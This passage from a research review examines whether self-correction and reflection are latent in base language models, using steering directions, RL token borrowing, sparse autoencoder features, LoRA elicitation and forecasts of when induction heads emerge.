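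Adding this direction, which was computed from the base model, to the fine-tuned model's activations made the fine-tuned model write "wait" and "hmm" far more often. The base model never wrote either word when the direction was added to its own activations, at any strength. A direction computed from the fine-tuned model had the same effects. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Several control directions had much weaker effects. The base model's direction did not simply raise the probability of the word "wait".

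The base model did not backtrack under any condition in this experiment, so the result is not evidence that backtracking was latent there in the usual sense. The base model already had a representation that fine-tuning then connected to this new behaviour. Ward and colleagues suggest that the direction represents a more abstract concept, which the two models use differently. If they are right, a developer could not make the base model backtrack by steering it in the same way, but might need less training to teach it to backtrack than if the representation were missing.

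The negative result for the base model and the positive result both depend on a count of "wait" and "hmm". This count would miss the "think again" that Llama models often prefer. It would also include cases like one in which the steered model kept writing "Wait" while it argued in circles about whether 1011 is a prime number. The direction was active in many places where the fine-tuned model did not backtrack, so it would make a poor probe for backtracking even though steering with it works. Ward and colleagues tested only this one pair of models and describe their result mainly as an existence proof.

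Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, found a way to make a base model reflect more often. On 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B reflected in 0.6% of its replies. When the researchers gave it the reasoning of a fine-tuned version of the same model, cut off just before that version wrote "wait", it reflected in 18.6% of cases. By the usual definition, reflection was therefore latent in the base model. But the borrowed text was in the style of a reasoning model, so the base model may have written "wait" because the word fits that style, without detecting any problem. Cutting the same transcripts at places where the fine-tuned model went on without reflecting could separate the two explanations.

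Zhu and colleagues also report that steering works on models without reasoning training. In Qwen2.5-7B, strengthening a reflection direction raised accuracy on competition problems from 44.8% to 56.8%. This seems to contradict Ward and colleagues, but the two studies used different measures and steering methods. Zhu and colleagues reported accuracy and reply length, which roughly doubled from 1,294 to 2,671 tokens. The model may simply have written out more of its working, as other base models did after a two-token cue. Zhu and colleagues also steered by amplifying whatever activity already lay along the direction, instead of adding a fixed amount.

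Weakening the direction in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-7B shortened its replies by about a third but lowered its accuracy only from 92.7% to 91.2%. This agrees with Kang, Deng and colleagues' finding that most reflection in such models changes nothing.

### Borrowing a few decisions from an RL model

Researchers can also intervene on the text a model writes. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) generated replies using both a base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and a version of it trained with RL. At each position, a program compared each model's most probable token. If the two tokens matched, the program sampled the next token from the base model. If they differed, it used the RL model's choice. The table shows the results of this method and of several simpler changes to the base model on 120 AIME problems.

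| How the reply was written | Right with one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice at disagreements | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the RL model's choice at disagreements | 18.4% |
| RL model | 19.3% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |

The program used the RL model's choice for only about 4% of tokens but recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL. On an easier test, it recovered between 86.5% and 106.6% of the gain for three pairs of models. The opening word alone accounted for about a third of the gain on the AIME problems, which agrees with the earlier experiments on cues. The later choices added more.

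The 4% figure understates the RL model's contribution. The combined replies averaged 6,217 tokens, so the RL model chose about 250 tokens in each, at exactly the points where the base model would have chosen differently. The experiment shows where the two models differ, but not that the base model could have made those choices on its own.

Zhang and colleagues also give good evidence that "wait" helps only in the right places. The RL model wrote the word about 5.7 times per reply and the base model 0.3 times, but inserting it by rule cut the base model's accuracy by more than half. They also examined 38 successful combined replies to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About three quarters of the borrowed tokens that changed the text were ordinary content words. Opening words, pause words such as "Wait" and the prefix "Re" made up only 2.6%, so looking only for reflective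 words would miss most of what RL changed.

### Tracking features through RL

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for the changes in the model's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary (here, 32 of 12,288 at a time). They trained a single dictionary on activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and its RL checkpoints, so they could follow each feature through training. Researchers often train a separate dictionary for each model, which makes feature 500 in one unrelated to feature 500 in another.

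The features that RL strengthened most were active on arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the marks that set off formulas. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 of 600 training steps. When the researchers added these features to the starting model's activations, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the RL model's 17.5%. Accuracy regardless of format rose only from 27.5% to 33.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the measured gain from this short RL run therefore came from putting answers where the grading program could find them.

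The researchers also identified a group of features linked to arithmetic. Removing them from the RL model lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a group of formatting features had almost no effect. But strengthening the arithmetic features in the starting model produced only about 6 of the 34 points that RL had added. The RL model depends on these features for arithmetic, but activating them in the starting model is not enough to match its ability. Failing to produce an ability by steering is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the necessary parts.

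A separate test used 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed under greedy decoding but solved after RL. The starting model solved all 29 at least once in 64 sampled attempts. RL was therefore not needed to make these problems solvable. However, the starting model already solved them in 23.5% of single attempts on average, so the test provides little evidence about problems that a starting model almost never solves. The study also found that 2,000 more steps of RL raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% when format did not count, so longer training may improve reasoning as well as formatting.

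### Light fine-tuning as a test

A small amount of extra training can also test for an ability. If a few examples bring it out, the model was probably close to having it already. In 2024, Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning this way to predict which abilities would emerge in larger models.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model the ability, rather than reveal that the model already had it. Probes have the same problem, since a powerful probe may learn to do the task itself. Limiting how much fine-tuning can change the model helps. A common method, LoRA, keeps the original parameters fixed and learns a small adjustment to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, a "rank-8" adjustment has 65,536 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4% as many.

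Ye and colleagues used such adjustments to compare error detection with error correction. For a model trained only on correct solutions, a rank-8 change to one layer was enough to read out whether the model could calculate a quantity yet. But LoRA training on many solutions with corrections did not significantly improve its accuracy, and the smallest adjustments lowered it. Training all the parameters did improve accuracy, but it took as much text as the original training. The rank-8 change seems to have elicited detection, while full training seems to have taught correction.

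Most cases are less clear. In Tsui's experiment, training on thousands of reasoning transcripts reduced Llama-3.1-8B's blind spot, but this training could easily have taught the model a new habit. Adding "Wait" had a similar effect without any training, which is better evidence that the ability was latent.

A useful control is to give an earlier checkpoint the same fine-tuning. If the late checkpoint needs 100 examples to learn to correct errors and the early one needs 10,000, the late one was clearly closer to having the ability, whether or not one calls it latent. If both need 100, both probably learned the ability from the examples. The test should also include kinds of error that were not in the examples, because a model can learn to repair one kind without learning to check its work in general.

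### Signs that appear before an ability

If some internal change regularly comes before an ability, developers could use it as a warning. If models learn skills in a fixed order, developers might also be able to predict roughly when an ability will appear. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested whether the order is fixed, using 91 simple tasks such as copying a word, making it plural or translating it. They recorded when models from four families (410 million to 13 billion parameters) first passed a fixed accuracy on each task during pre-training.

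Tasks emerged in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Copying came early, followed by changes of case, then changes of word form, then tasks such as translation that require knowledge. Combined tasks, such as translating a word and then reversing it, usually came after their parts. But 22 of 76 cases were exceptions, including three where the combined task came before both parts. Agreement between models fell substantially when the researchers defined emergence as reaching some fraction of each model's own best score, because a weak model can reach a fraction of a low score very early.

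Liu, Sun and colleagues also predicted the learning curve of a combined task from the curves of tasks that produced similar activations. The predictions matched the shape of the real curves well, with an average R² of 0.68 to 0.84 for most models, where 1 is a perfect match. However, the researchers computed each task's activations only from prompts that the model had answered correctly, so the method can't give advance warning of an ability that a model lacks entirely.

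In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) forecast the emergence of induction in training runs that had not finished. Induction means continuing a repeated passage by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. An attention head that does this is called an induction head. Models usually first develop a simpler head that attends to the previous token, and Howe used that head as the warning sign.

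In 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random seed, induction emerged between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The warning sign appeared a median of 975 steps earlier and predicted the order in which the runs developed induction almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.977). The training loss predicted the order equally well, but only about 50 steps ahead, when the jump was already under way. Howe then posted the prediction rule in a public code repository and tested it, unchanged, on new runs. Induction emerged within the predicted 300-step window in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

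Several of Howe's other rules and predictions failed:

- **False alarms.** Howe designed a language in which attending to the previous token is useful in itself, then prevented the models from learning induction. The warning sign appeared in all ten runs, although the ability never did. Requiring an early improvement in behaviour as well removed these false alarms.
- **A fixed delay.** Halving the learning rate or the batch size (the amount of text per training step) more than doubled the time between the warning and the ability. Howe replaced the fixed delay with a proportion, since the warning usually came about 84% of the way to emergence. The new rule was right in all five runs of another blind test.
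- **A misleading probe.** In separate experiments on networks that memorize their training examples long before they generalize, one probe seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. It failed a confirmation test because it had mostly detected the experimenters' changes to the training, not the coming ability.
- **Public checkpoints.** Five series of Pythia models all acquired induction after about the same number of tokens, so they could not show whether the method predicts differences between runs.

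The false alarms matter most for self-correction. A model might develop an internal signal for errors because the signal helps it predict text, but never use it to correct its own work. The models that Ye and colleagues trained on correct solutions came close to this. A forecaster would therefore need runs where the signal forms without self-correction, as well as runs where both appear. Howe also knew from earlier research which warning sign to look for, whereas nobody has identified a comparable one for self-correction.

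### From small models to large ones

Howe's main results come from two-layer models, and Ye and colleagues' results come from small models trained only on artificial problems. These experiments can show that a behavior is possible, such as detecting errors without correcting them. They give little idea of how common the behavior is in large models trained on varied text, which may include many examples of people and other models correcting themselves.

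Even a modest change in model size can affect the findings. Du, Tang and colleagues found that RL strengthened similar formatting features in models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. But when they removed features to test which ones the models needed, they got clear results only for the smallest model. The experiments on borrowed tokens and on steering used models with at most 8 billion parameters.

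The methods should carry over better than the numbers. A developer can train a probe on a large model's own errors, or compare the model's token choices before and after RL. To do the same, outside researchers need the model's parameters, or at least its token probabilities for borrowed tokens. Forecasting is harder to scale up. Howe trained dozens of models with the same settings, and others in which the ability could not form, but a developer usually trains its largest model only once.
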